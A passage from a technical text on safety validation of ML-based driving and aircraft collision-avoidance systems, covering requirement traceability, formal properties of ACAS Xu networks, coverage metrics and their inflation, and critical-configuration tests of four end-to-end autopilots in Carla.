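A vehicle that never leaves the depot satisfies R-1, so the specification also needs requirements on completing deliveries and on unnecessary braking (H-2). A vehicle may still be acceptable if it makes one unnecessary stop, so the braking requirement is better written as a rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses an example from ISO 21448, the international standard on road-vehicle hazards that can arise without a malfunction. In the example, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end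 collisions. The system must brake unnecessarily less often than human drivers have such collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, the limit would be one unnecessary braking per three million kilometres.

### Listing the states and tracing them to tests

The states to test come from the formula and the loss scenarios. The formula supplies speed, distance and road surface, and the team chooses values close to the limits. The loss scenarios supply everything that could make the vehicle react late or wrongly, such as clothing, darkness, parked vans and remote assistants. The table shows four entries from the delivery team's list. R-2 is the speed limit near hidden areas.

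| Loss scenario | State to test | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses a dark coat | 30 km/h on a wet night; a person in a dark hooded coat enters the path 18 m ahead | R-1 | T-41 |
| A van hides the person | 30 km/h on a wet road, 40 m before a van; a person steps out when the vehicle is 10 m away | R-2, R-1 | T-57 |
| The software releases the brakes too soon | A person enters the path 20 m ahead on a dry road and stands still for a minute | R-1 | T-63 |
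| The software treats an old image as new | The millisecond counter is one second from its limit; a person enters the path 14 m ahead on a dry road | R-1 | T-88 |

In T-57, the vehicle passes only if it has already slowed down by the time the person appears.

Following the links from requirements to tests reveals any requirements that have no test, and following them back reveals tests with no stated reason to be in the suite. The links also show what to revise after a change. If new tyres raise braking deceleration on wet roads from 3 to 4 m/s², the shortest distance for R-1 falls from 16.7 to 13.8 metres. Every test that the team had placed just beyond the old limit then becomes easier without being edited.

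Khastgir and colleagues extended STPA to generate test scenarios for automated driving, according to *UniSTPA* (2025). In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shin proposes turning STPA's loss scenarios into planted faults. For example, a tester would delete a detected vehicle from the messages between perception and planning, then check whether any test fails. The proposal is a research plan and does not yet include an experiment.

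Even a short list of factors has a large number of combinations, so the team also needs a rule for choosing which to run.

### A network with formal properties: ACAS Xu

R-1 applies to the whole vehicle. For some networks, engineers can also write requirements on the network itself. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

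Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex*. One states that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The property applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly head-on), and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

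Katz and colleagues' program proved this property for all 42 networks on which they checked it. The proof covers every input in the region, which random testing would rarely reach because only about one in 40 million inputs drawn evenly from the networks' full range would fall inside it. The program also found an input that violated another property. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but it did neither.

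These proofs guarantee only the properties as written. The head-on property rules out one wrong answer but would still allow a turn that increased the danger. It does not apply at 1,400 feet or cover errors in the sensors that measure the distance. But a reviewer can see exactly which inputs it covers, which is rarely possible with a network that processes camera images.

### What a person looks like in pixels

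The ACAS Xu properties can be written down because each input is a physical quantity. An equivalent property for the delivery vehicle's camera network would have to define which arrays of pixel values show a person. Nobody can write that definition, which is why the team trained a network. Engineers usually specify the whole system's behaviour, the data, or the relations between the network's outputs instead.

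Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for writing specifications at the system level because safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements rather than pixels. R-1 follows this approach. In simulation, the oracle has access to the person's position, so it doesn't need the image.

A requirement on the vehicle can also lead to one on the network. Suppose a person enters the path 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h on a wet road. The vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop, which leaves 3.3 metres, or 0.39 seconds. If the camera takes ten images a second, the network may miss the person in the first three images but not in the fourth as well. An average detection rate cannot express this limit, because a network that finds people in 99% of images will meet it if the misses are scattered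 but may break it if they come in runs of ten. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that the network report its uncertainty and the conditions in which its output is reliable, so that the planning software can slow the vehicle when uncertainty is high. Deriving such limits for a whole vehicle is much harder than for this example, and Nolte and colleagues describe it as an open problem.

Specifying the data means stating what the training and test sets must contain. In Nolte and colleagues' case, the gap in the specification means the training data must include labelled hidden areas. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a general procedure. Engineers describe the operating domain in words, divide it into dimensions such as weather and road type, list the scenarios formally, compare an existing dataset with them, and then remove or add data. They can check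 whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions match the domain. The delivery team might require 500 test images of people for every combination of weather and light. Rabe has not yet applied the procedure to the public driving datasets chosen to evaluate it, so its practical benefit is unknown. Meeting the data requirement shows only that the network had the chance to learn, so the team still has to test what it learned.

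Testers can use metamorphic relations, which are expected relations between a network's outputs, to check the network without knowing the correct answer for any single image. If they darken an image slightly, the network should still find the same people in the same places. If they mirror it, the detections should move to the mirrored positions. A darkening test would catch the error that Pei and colleagues found in a steering network, which steered into a guardrail when they darkened an image. However, a network that never finds anyone satisfies both relations, so they can only supplement tests with known answers.

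### Hazards missing from the specification

The main objection to specification-based validation is that a hazard missing from the specification will also be missing from the tests. Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. A team that derived its tests from a specification with the same omission could have reached 100% coverage without testing a case where someone crossed between crosswalks, and the coverage figure would have made the omission harder to notice.

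In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid add that people and networks categorize the world differently. People expect fog and rain to be difficult for a network because they find them difficult themselves, but a network may cope with fog and fail on something that would not confuse any person. For example, a widely used object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. A list built from human categories does not include such failures, and Ryan and McDermid warn that relying on one will create false confidence. They also cite the Tempe crash, although it illustrates the first objection at least as well because of the omission in Uber's design.

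To deal with missing hazards, ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause the vehicle to behave hazardously. The examples are for the delivery vehicle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crosses 40 m ahead on a dry day, and the vehicle stops | A person steps out from behind a van, which the vehicle approaches too fast |
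| Unknown | Nobody has considered a person in a carnival costume, but the vehicle would stop | Nobody has considered a person in a thick hooded coat, and the network would miss them |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers treat the two hazardous groups differently. Developers evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. One common scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones, so counting scenarios is not enough in either group.

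ISO (2022) also covers faults in the specification itself, defining an "insufficiency of specification" that may be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. The standard therefore accepts the objection and relies on other methods to find what the specification leaves out. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests before release, and requires a plan for monitoring the vehicles afterwards. Their review of ways to reduce test driving found none that could fully replace it. When driving reveals a new hazard, the team adds a requirement, a state and a test, and the scenario moves from unknown to known. A second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

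The division helps less with the mismatch between human and network categories. Ryan and McDermid suggest examining the network to find out which situations it actually handles, but say they are unsure how feasible this is. A simpler partial remedy is to look for failures without sorting the situations first. If the delivery vehicle's radar tracks a moving object that its camera network does not report, the team can save the images and work out later what they have in common. This method will miss any object that neither sensor detects.

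The team can also estimate how much its record of situations leaves out. Suppose it has recorded 10,000 scenarios and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next scenario will be of a new kind:

kinds seen exactly once ÷ scenarios recorded = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%

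We can see why by removing one scenario at random from the record and comparing it with the other 9,999. None of them will be of the same kind only if that kind occurred once in the record, and the chance of picking such a scenario is 40 in 10,000. The next scenario from the street should be of a new kind about as often. If the company's 500 vehicles each make 40 trips a day and meet one scenario per trip, they will meet 20,000 scenarios a day, about 80 of them of kinds not in the record.

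This reasoning assumes that recorded and future scenarios are all drawn independently from the same mix. Data recorded in summer can't be used to estimate the rate of new situations in winter or in another city. Repeated trips down the same street can make the estimate too low, because the same few situations recur and few kinds appear only once.

The result also depends on how the team defines a kind. If it records clothing, it will find more kinds that occur once, and the estimate will rise. If it puts every encounter with a person into one kind, the estimate for encounters with people will fall to zero. A person in a hooded coat will then never count as new, even if the network classifies them as something else.

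Finally, 0.4% is the combined probability of all the missing kinds. It doesn't measure how many kinds are missing, which could be fifty or fifty thousand, or how many of them are dangerous. If one new scenario in a hundred were hazardous, the fleet would meet a hazardous one about every 30 hours.

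## Measuring coverage against the specification

To turn the requirement to stop for people into a list of coverage items, the delivery team splits each factor into classes, picks values to test within each class, removes impossible combinations, and decides which remaining combinations the suite must include.

### Classes and boundary values

Suppose the team takes six factors from its operating domain and hazard analysis.

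| Factor | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry, wet road after rain, rain, fog | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Road layout | straight street, bend, junction, crosswalk, driveway exit | 5 |
| Speed | up to 10, 10–20, 20–25, 25–30 km/h | 4 |
| Person | adult, child, person with a walking frame, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle | 5 |
| Hidden from view at first | yes, no | 2 |

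The team uses the vehicle's speed 40 metres before the encounter. If the team used the speed at the moment a hidden person appears, a vehicle that correctly slowed down near a parked van would never fill the top speed band.

One test can represent a whole class only if the system handles everything in the class the same way, and engineers cannot check this by reading a network's code. Within the class "child", for example, the network might detect children in light coats but miss those in dark ones.

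Even physical classes can be too wide. On a dry road, the delivery vehicle needs 8.3 metres to stop from 25 km/h and 11.1 metres from 30 km/h, yet a test at either speed counts as covering the top speed band. Testers therefore use boundary values, which lie at the edges of a class. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) requires tests at both edges of every class of a continuous factor, where feasible, and at any other value where safety changes abruptly. It also recommends classes that respect known orderings, such as that a slippery road is never easier than a dry one. If the team can run only one test per speed band, it should use the band's top speed. For dusk, nobody knows beforehand whether the brighter or the darker edge is harder for the network, so the team needs to test both.

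The team sets distance separately, so it is not in the table. In each test where the person is in full view, the team places them at the shortest distance at which R-1, the stopping requirement, applies. At that distance, a vehicle that fails to react will fail the test.

### Removing impossible combinations

The six factors have 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 2,400 full combinations. If the specification excluded fog at night, the list would lose 200 of them. Leaving impossible combinations in the list makes 100% coverage unreachable, but removing possible ones is worse, because a deleted combination no longer shows up as a gap. For example, if the team deleted hidden people at crosswalks because parking there is illegal, it would remove 240 combinations that can occur, since vans park there anyway.

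Physics gives a safer reason for removing a combination than rules or habits do. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They started with 192,000 combinations of height difference, vertical speed and time until the aircraft are closest. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and their own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near collision means a height difference of no more than 100 feet. With t seconds left, the aircraft can therefore get that close only if their height difference is at most

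100 + 53.3 × t feet

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. Stefani and colleagues removed combinations beyond the limit and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416. Their existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 6,455 combinations on the original list (3.36%) and 2,001 on the reduced one (2.62%). More than two-thirds of the combinations the simulations covered were irrelevant by this standard.

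Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to defend than the height limit. A faulty network could advise the pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, so the exclusion assumes some of the good behaviour that the tests should check.

### Choosing how many factors to combine

Testing all 2,400 combinations may be impractical, especially on a real road. A common compromise is to measure t-way coverage. This is the share of all value combinations for any t factors that appear in at least one test. With t = 2, it is called pairwise coverage. The delivery vehicle's six factors form 15 pairs, such as weather and light, which have 217 pairs of values in total, such as rain and night. Each test contains 15 of these 217 pairs of values, one for each pair of factors.

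A pairwise suite needs at least 25 tests, because road layout and person each have five classes and a test can contain only one of their 25 pairs. A standard construction covers all 217 pairs in 25 tests. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from the European aviation regulator anticipates pairwise coverage of the operating domain's parameters for systems that use machine learning.

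Pairwise coverage can miss the case that worries the team most. Suppose that case is a hidden child stepping out at night in rain. The four values (hidden, child, night and rain) form six pairs, and three tests can cover all six pairs without any test including all four values.

| Test | Person | Light | Weather | Hidden | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | child | night | rain | no | child–night, child–rain, night–rain |
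| B | child | day | dry | yes | child–hidden |
| C | adult | night | rain | yes | night–hidden, rain–hidden |

Weather, light, person and concealment have 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations. A suite of 30 tests with 100% pairwise coverage can cover at most 30 of these, or 25%. Full three-way coverage does not guarantee that a particular combination is tested either, because four tests can cover every triple of its values without any one test including all four values.

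The team can fix this by requiring all 120 combinations of these four factors, which its hazard analysis links to late or missed detection, and only pairs for everything else. The 120 tests can also cover all 217 pairs if the team spreads the road layouts and speeds evenly among them. This is four times as many tests as the 30-test suite, but covering all combinations for every group of four factors would take 400 or more.

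Such a suite could still test the hidden child only at 10 km/h. To prevent that, the team can run all 60 combinations with a hidden person in the top speed band. It then needs three more tests to pair "hidden" with the three lower bands, for a total of 123.

| Rule | Fewest tests | Hidden child at night in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | may be missing |
| Every triple | at least 100 | may be missing |
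| Every pair, and all 120 combinations of the four hazard-linked factors | 120 | included, perhaps at low speed |
| The same, with every hidden-person combination at top speed | 123 | included at top speed |
| Every group of four values | at least 400 | included, perhaps at low speed |
| Every full combination | 2,400 | included at every speed and on every layout |

The saving depends on the hazard analysis. The 123 tests include the hidden child at night, in rain and at top speed, on only one of the five road layouts. If the network fails in that situation only on bends, the suite will probably miss the fault. Each combination also needs enough repeats to give a reliable failure rate, which is a separate calculation.

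### Weights and combined scores

The methods so far require one test for every item on the list, however dangerous it is. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts ask for more tests of important conditions. Each value gets a weight, and the number of tests required for a combination is normally the product of its values' weights. If "hidden" has weight 3, "night" has weight 2 and everything else has weight 1, the pair "hidden at night" needs six tests and "visible by day" needs one. Projection coverage is then

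Σ min(tests run, tests required) ÷ Σ tests required

where both sums cover every possible combination of values of every k factors. Here k plays the same role as t. Because of the minimum, a thousand tests of an easy pair earn no more credit than the one test it requires.

In a small example, Cheng and colleagues place six data points in a space with three factors of three classes each, and give every value a weight of 2. Coverage is 15/18, or 83%, for single values but only 18/108, or 17%, for pairs. The advantage of small k grows with the number of factors. With 20 factors of three classes each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

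Like t-way coverage, projection coverage misses combinations of more than k factors. It also assigns weights to individual values, so the team cannot require more tests only for a hidden child at night in rain. Raising the weights of "hidden", "child", "night" and "rain" would also require more tests of visible adults in daytime rain.

A severity-weighted score avoids that problem by giving each item its own weight:

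coverage = total weight of the items covered ÷ total weight of all items

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) applies this formula to acceptance criteria, the checkable conditions that engineers derive from requirements. A criterion counts as covered only if a reviewer can trace it to evidence in the evaluation record. The formula also works for combinations of conditions. Suppose the delivery team gives a weight of 10 to the 12 most dangerous of its 120 combinations and a weight of 1 to the other 108, for a total weight of 228. A suite that covers only the 108 less dangerous combinations scores 90% without weights and 47% with them.

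However, a suite that misses only the hidden child at night in rain still scores 218/228, or 96%. Any average lets many easy items make up for a missing dangerous one, so the most dangerous items need their own rule. *JTA* (2026) has such a rule for a related task, in which reviewers grade whether a system's interfaces let testers control and observe what they need to. To get the top grade, a system must have at least 80% of the required points and every critical point. Missing one critical point is enough for the lowest grade. Reviewers may use unequal weights only if they can justify them by the scenario's criticality or a safety analysis, and they should report how sensitive the result is to the weights.

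Weighting dimensions equally also treats gaps in them as equally severe. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores methods for generating driving scenarios on six equally weighted dimensions, each from 0.1 to 1. One dimension is the presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A method with the lowest score on that dimension and full marks on the other five gets 85 out of 100. That total would be a poor guide for a team whose main hazard is hitting a person.

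Scores that mix different values of t have a similar weakness. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for simulated driving, combines the two kinds of coverage as

α × (weighted coverage of single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

where α is between 0 and 1. The first five-test suite for the delivery vehicle covered all 14 single values but only 15 of 65 pairs, or 23%. With every factor weighted equally, its combined score is 62% if α is 0.5 and 85% if α is 0.8. The team would learn more from the two separate figures.

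### Coverage of recorded driving

Many teams take test scenarios from recordings of real traffic, so they also need to know whether the recordings cover the domain and whether the extracted scenarios cover the recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose one measure for the first question and three for the second. They sort scenarios into categories, such as a car cutting in, and add tags for details, such as a truck or a slower vehicle nearby.

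| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Σ min(n, scenarios in the category with the tag) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories) | two tags that never occur together, such as "night" and "rain" |
| Time | moments within at least one scenario ÷ all recorded moments | a second hazard at a moment that already counts |
| Actors | relevant road users in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users | a person who appears in a scenario only after the danger has passed |
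| Actors over time | average share of each road user's relevant time that falls within a scenario | anything absent from the recordings |

In the first formula, the sum covers every pairing of a tag with a category, and n is the number of scenarios wanted for each. The fourth measure corrects a fault in the third. If a child is near the delivery vehicle for ten seconds but belongs to a scenario for only two of them, the child counts fully towards actor coverage but only 20% towards actor-over-time coverage.

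De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100% with n = 10, so every tag occurred in at least ten scenarios of every category. But all the tags described vehicles and their positions or movements, so the result doesn't measure coverage of fog or pedestrians.

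Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either no other road user was nearby or none fitted any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise time coverage to 100%. The new category may be sensible, but it would raise the score without any more driving.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a later review, repeats an earlier recommendation that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. A measure that meets both conditions can still be lenient. One published score described in the review treats each continuous parameter separately, so it would give full credit for high speeds and short distances even if no test combined them.

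### Coverage as an area on a map

Instance-space adequacy replaces the list of combinations with a map. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, describe each test by features such as speed and use machine learning to find the features that best separate failed tests from passed ones. They then project the tests onto a plane so that tests with similar features lie close together, and calculate

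coverage = area that the tests occupy ÷ area that possible tests could occupy

The second area is estimated by combining the highest and lowest values of all the features, discarding combinations that contradict strong correlations between features, and outlining the rest. Testers can see empty regions at a glance and write tests to fill them.

The method can miss the cases that the delivery team fears. If the existing tests contain many people by day and few at night, the correlation between crowds and daylight may lead the method to discard crowded night streets as unlikely. It also excludes isolated tests so that outliers do not distort the area. For a suite of 2,500 tests, its formula sets the minimum for a dense region at 50 tests, so a few tests of a hidden child at night, far from the others on the map, would add nothing to coverage.

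Neelofar and Aleti checked their measures on two existing test suites, with 28,964 scenarios for the Apollo driving system and 5,639 for lane keeping. From each suite they drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests, with failure rates between 5% and 75%. The correlation between coverage and the number of failures was moderate and not statistically significant. The area occupied by failed tests alone correlated strongly and significantly with the number of failures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because samples with more failures would tend to spread them over a larger area anyway. A team can also calculate that area only after running the tests.

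Simpler geometric measures also have problems, which Stefani and colleagues summarise in both of their papers. One measure uses the smallest convex region that contains all the tests, so a suite with tests only at the edges can score highly even though the middle is untested. Another adds up the volumes of spheres around each test, which can give more than 100% coverage if the spheres are large.

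### Coverage of hazards and failure modes

All these measures depend on the chosen factors or features, and some dangerous states lie outside them. The delivery team's test T-88 starts with the millisecond counter one second from its limit. None of the six factors describes the counter, so a suite could contain all 2,400 combinations and still omit that test. Hazard coverage catches the omission:

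hazard coverage = hazards with at least one test ÷ hazards listed

Teams can apply the same formula to unsafe control actions, loss scenarios or known failure modes. Zheng and colleagues argue for defining adequacy by the system's specifications and hazards, and for testing close to the limits of what engineers have verified. They also argue for testing the change from normal to degraded operation. For the delivery vehicle, these tests would include snow starting to fall or a remote assistant no longer answering.

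Hazard coverage alone is a weak requirement, because one easy test per hazard is enough to reach 100%. Arab and colleagues combine it with the other approaches in four constraints, which they developed for a system that steers around an obstacle when braking alone may not prevent a collision. The right-hand column applies the constraints to the delivery vehicle.

| Constraint | Requirement | Delivery vehicle |
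|---|---|---|
| Cells | tests in cell c ≥ n_c, for every listed combination of classes c | at least one test for each of the 120 hazard-linked combinations |
| Boundaries | a test at both edges of each class of a continuous factor, where feasible | tests at 25 and 30 km/h for the top band |
| Combinations | t-way coverage of the influential factors = 100%, with t = 2 or 3 | all 217 pairs |
| Malfunctions | tests of malfunction m ≥ n_m, for every listed malfunction m | late braking, tested across the situations in which it is dangerous |

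The tests for each malfunction must also satisfy the first three constraints within the region where that malfunction is hazardous. Arab and colleagues build a small suite by starting with the boundary tests, adding combinations, choosing tests for each malfunction that also fill empty cells, and finally adding tests where the risk is high.

Since t is at most 3, the third constraint does not guarantee a test with the hidden child at night in rain. The first constraint guarantees one only if the team includes that combination among its cells, and the fourth only if the hazard analysis has identified a malfunction for which the combination matters.

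### How a score becomes inflated

Coarse classes are the easiest way to raise a coverage score. Suppose the delivery team reduces weather to dry or wet, light to day or dark, and person to adult or child. Combined with the two classes for concealment, these give 16 combinations instead of 120. A set of 30 tests, which could cover at most 25% of the original combinations, can now cover all of them.

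For VerticalCAS, merging input values raised measured coverage from at most about 0.1% to 3.36%. Before applying the physical limits, Stefani and colleagues reduced the list from 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000. They merged the nine possible values of the system's previous advice into one class and did the same with 32 bands of the other aircraft's vertical speed. The tests covered 6,455 combinations on the shorter list. Because the other aircraft's vertical speed was fixed in the scenarios, these correspond to at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 combinations on the longer list.

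Stefani and colleagues explain that the previous advice keeps the system from switching back and forth and does not describe the aircraft's positions. But it can affect whether the next advice is correct. In ACAS Xu, the violation Katz and colleagues found occurred when the previous advice was a weak left turn. A list that merged all previous advice into one class could not show whether anyone had tested that case.

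Finer lists also seem to predict fault detection better, at least for formal specifications. *Evaluating scenario based validation of Asmeta specifications* compared 272 test suites by how many planted faults they detected. Suites with higher average coverage tended to detect more faults, although the correlation was only moderate. Coverage of the individual rules inside each named rule was a better guide to a suite's quality than coverage of whole named rules, which was not enough to judge a suite.

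A convenient choice of factors can inflate coverage, just as coarse classes can. Arab and colleagues report 100% parameter-space coverage for a case in which a truck blocks a junction. This covers 1,165 feasible combinations of the car's speed and the time to collision, all on a road with good grip. Their parameter table also lists ten levels of road friction and two passage widths, which makes 43 × 46 × 10 × 2 = 39,560 combinations. If the same share of these is feasible, their 1,880 simulations cover at most about 8% of the feasible combinations.

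The omitted factors strongly affect whether the car can avoid a collision. In simulations with one second to collision, the car could not avoid it at any speed when friction was below 0.3, roughly that of a snowy or icy road. In a small comparison of eight tests, steering around the truck always worked when the passage was wide and never when it was narrow. The 100% figure is correct for speed and time, but it does not cover the whole situation.

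A coverage score can also rise without useful evidence. *OB-CAIE* counts a criterion as covered if the recorded result is pass, fail or "cannot be determined". Counting failures is right, but a team that cannot tell whether its vehicle kept the one-metre gap has not usefully tested the requirement, so it should report undetermined results separately.

A team may count a condition as covered because it was planned, even though it never arose in the run. In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a truck that reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera watches for people behind it. Low sun can dazzle the camera. The Carla simulator accepts any sun position as a setting, but they judged that it could not reproduce the glare reliably. They marked its results as low-fidelity when the sun was within 10 degrees of the critical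 direction and no more than 10 degrees above the horizon, and moved those tests to a scale model of the truck with real hardware. A program that calculated coverage from the simulator's settings would still have counted "low sun" as covered.

Other road users can also keep a test from reaching its planned state. In one of the delivery team's simulations, a child is meant to step out from behind a van, but the vehicle first stops for a cyclist and the child walks into full view. The team should then record "child, visible", regardless of the test plan. Scenario languages can support this by recording values during the run. An example in ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* samples the time to collision when another car finishes changing lanes.

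Small suites are especially sensitive to such errors. A 30-test suite with full pairwise coverage must include all 25 pairs of road layout and person, so at least 20 of those pairs appear in only one test. If one randomly chosen run is invalid, there is at least a two-in-three chance that the suite no longer covers every pair.

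## Broad and specification-based testing compared on the same driving systems

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports broad and specification-based tests of the same four driving systems in the Carla simulator. The broad tests were four public benchmarks for the Carla Leaderboard, which ranks driving systems. The specification-based tests were critical-configuration tests, which start the car close to the limit of what it could still handle safely. Each kind of test exposed serious faults that the other missed.

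The four systems, InterFuser, Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive, are end-to-end, meaning a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and speed commands. LMDrive's network includes a language model that also accepts images, and InterFuser adds a conventional module that adjusts the car's speed to avoid obstacles. All four are open research systems published between 2022 and 2024, not current commercial ones, and none drove faster than 23 km/h in the simulator. The results are therefore better evidence about the two kinds of test than about cars now on the road.

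### Calculating a critical configuration

Suppose a car with a yield sign approaches a road that has priority. Another vehicle is arriving on that road, and a third is standing still beyond the junction. The car can either wait or go first. Going first is safe only if the car gets through before the arriving vehicle and can then stop behind the stationary one. This gives two minimum distances, both measured from the conflict point where the routes meet:

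distance of the arriving vehicle = time the car needs to reach the conflict point × speed limit

distance of the vehicle ahead = braking distance from the speed the car has reached

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 5 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the speed limit on the other road is 15 m/s. If the car accelerates all the way, its speed at the conflict point is

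√(5² + 2 × 2 × 20) = 10.2 m/s

The car takes (10.2 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2.6 seconds to get there. The arriving vehicle can cover about 39 metres in that time, so it must start at least that far away. The car then needs 10.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10.5 metres to stop, so the stationary vehicle must be at least 10.5 metres beyond the conflict point.

| Arriving vehicle starts | Safe choices for the car |
|---|---|
| under 39 m away | wait |
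| 39 to 60 m away | wait, or accelerate and go first |
| over 60 m away | wait, or go first without accelerating |

The last limit is based on the four seconds the car takes to cover 20 metres at a steady 5 m/s. Beyond 60 metres, a car that never detected the other vehicle could pass the test by luck.

The calculation assumes the worst behaviour that the traffic rules allow, with the arriving vehicle at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead stationary. If a car can safely go first, it still can when the arriving vehicle is slower or farther away. Li and colleagues use this property to rank tests by difficulty. A test is harder if it leaves the car fewer safe manoeuvres, and the hardest useful test leaves almost none. Because a safe manoeuvre always exists in these tests, they can hold the driving system responsible for any failure.

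The simple formula treats the vehicles as points, but in the experiments the car had to leave the whole area the two routes share, which was 20 metres long at junctions. With the numbers above, the car would have to cover 40 metres, and the two minimum distances would rise to about 65 and 18.5 metres. When the routes merge, the arriving vehicle also needs room to brake behind the car, which adds 22.5 metres at 15 m/s.

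End-to-end systems don't specify their acceleration or braking rates, so Li and colleagues measured them. To find a braking distance, for example, they moved an obstacle farther away until the car stopped without hitting it. They then tested merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with a yield sign or traffic lights. In most tests the car started at rest or at 4 m/s. They placed the arriving vehicle up to 40 metres away and the stationary one up to 520 metres away, so the tests covered easy cases as well as those at the limit. Carla can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran each test five times.

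### How the benchmarks score a drive

The four benchmarks contain 120 routes totalling about 125 kilometres. Between 100 and 200 other vehicles drive random routes on each map. At set points on a route, the benchmark may also trigger one of ten kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian running into the road. These kinds come from a US government list of situations that precede crashes, so the benchmarks are not purely random. But nobody chose the positions and speeds by calculating which would be critical for the car under test.

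The score for a route is

percentage of the route completed × a penalty factor for each incident

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without incident.

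The table compares these scores with the critical tests. The percentages come from a follow-up study in which Li and colleagues combined the results with those of four conventional driving systems. They are the share of tests with a transition failure, meaning an unsafe decision near the point where the right choice changes from waiting to going.

| System | Benchmark scores | Merging | Lane change | Yield-sign junction | Traffic lights |
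|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 to 79.5 | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| Transfuser | 49.1 to 76.1 | 6.8% | never changed lane | 71.5% | never crossed |
| MILE | 10.0 to 65.9 | 9.5% | never changed lane | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| LMDrive | 19.5 to 41.5 | 2.5% | never changed lane | unsafe almost throughout | unsafe throughout |

The follow-up lists Transfuser's waiting at a junction as a failure, but it is not a fault. The first study concludes that Transfuser had no safe way to go, because its top speed of 4 m/s is too slow to clear a 20-metre junction before the cross traffic gets a green light. LMDrive had real problems, often turning right when its route went straight ahead and sometimes driving onto the pavement.

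### Faults that the benchmarks missed

InterFuser had the highest score on all four benchmarks, yet it failed about two-thirds of the critical tests at yield signs. Starting from rest, it moved into the junction however close the other vehicle was, so it was safe only when that vehicle was about 24 metres or more away. The benchmarks recorded no collisions for it at such junctions.

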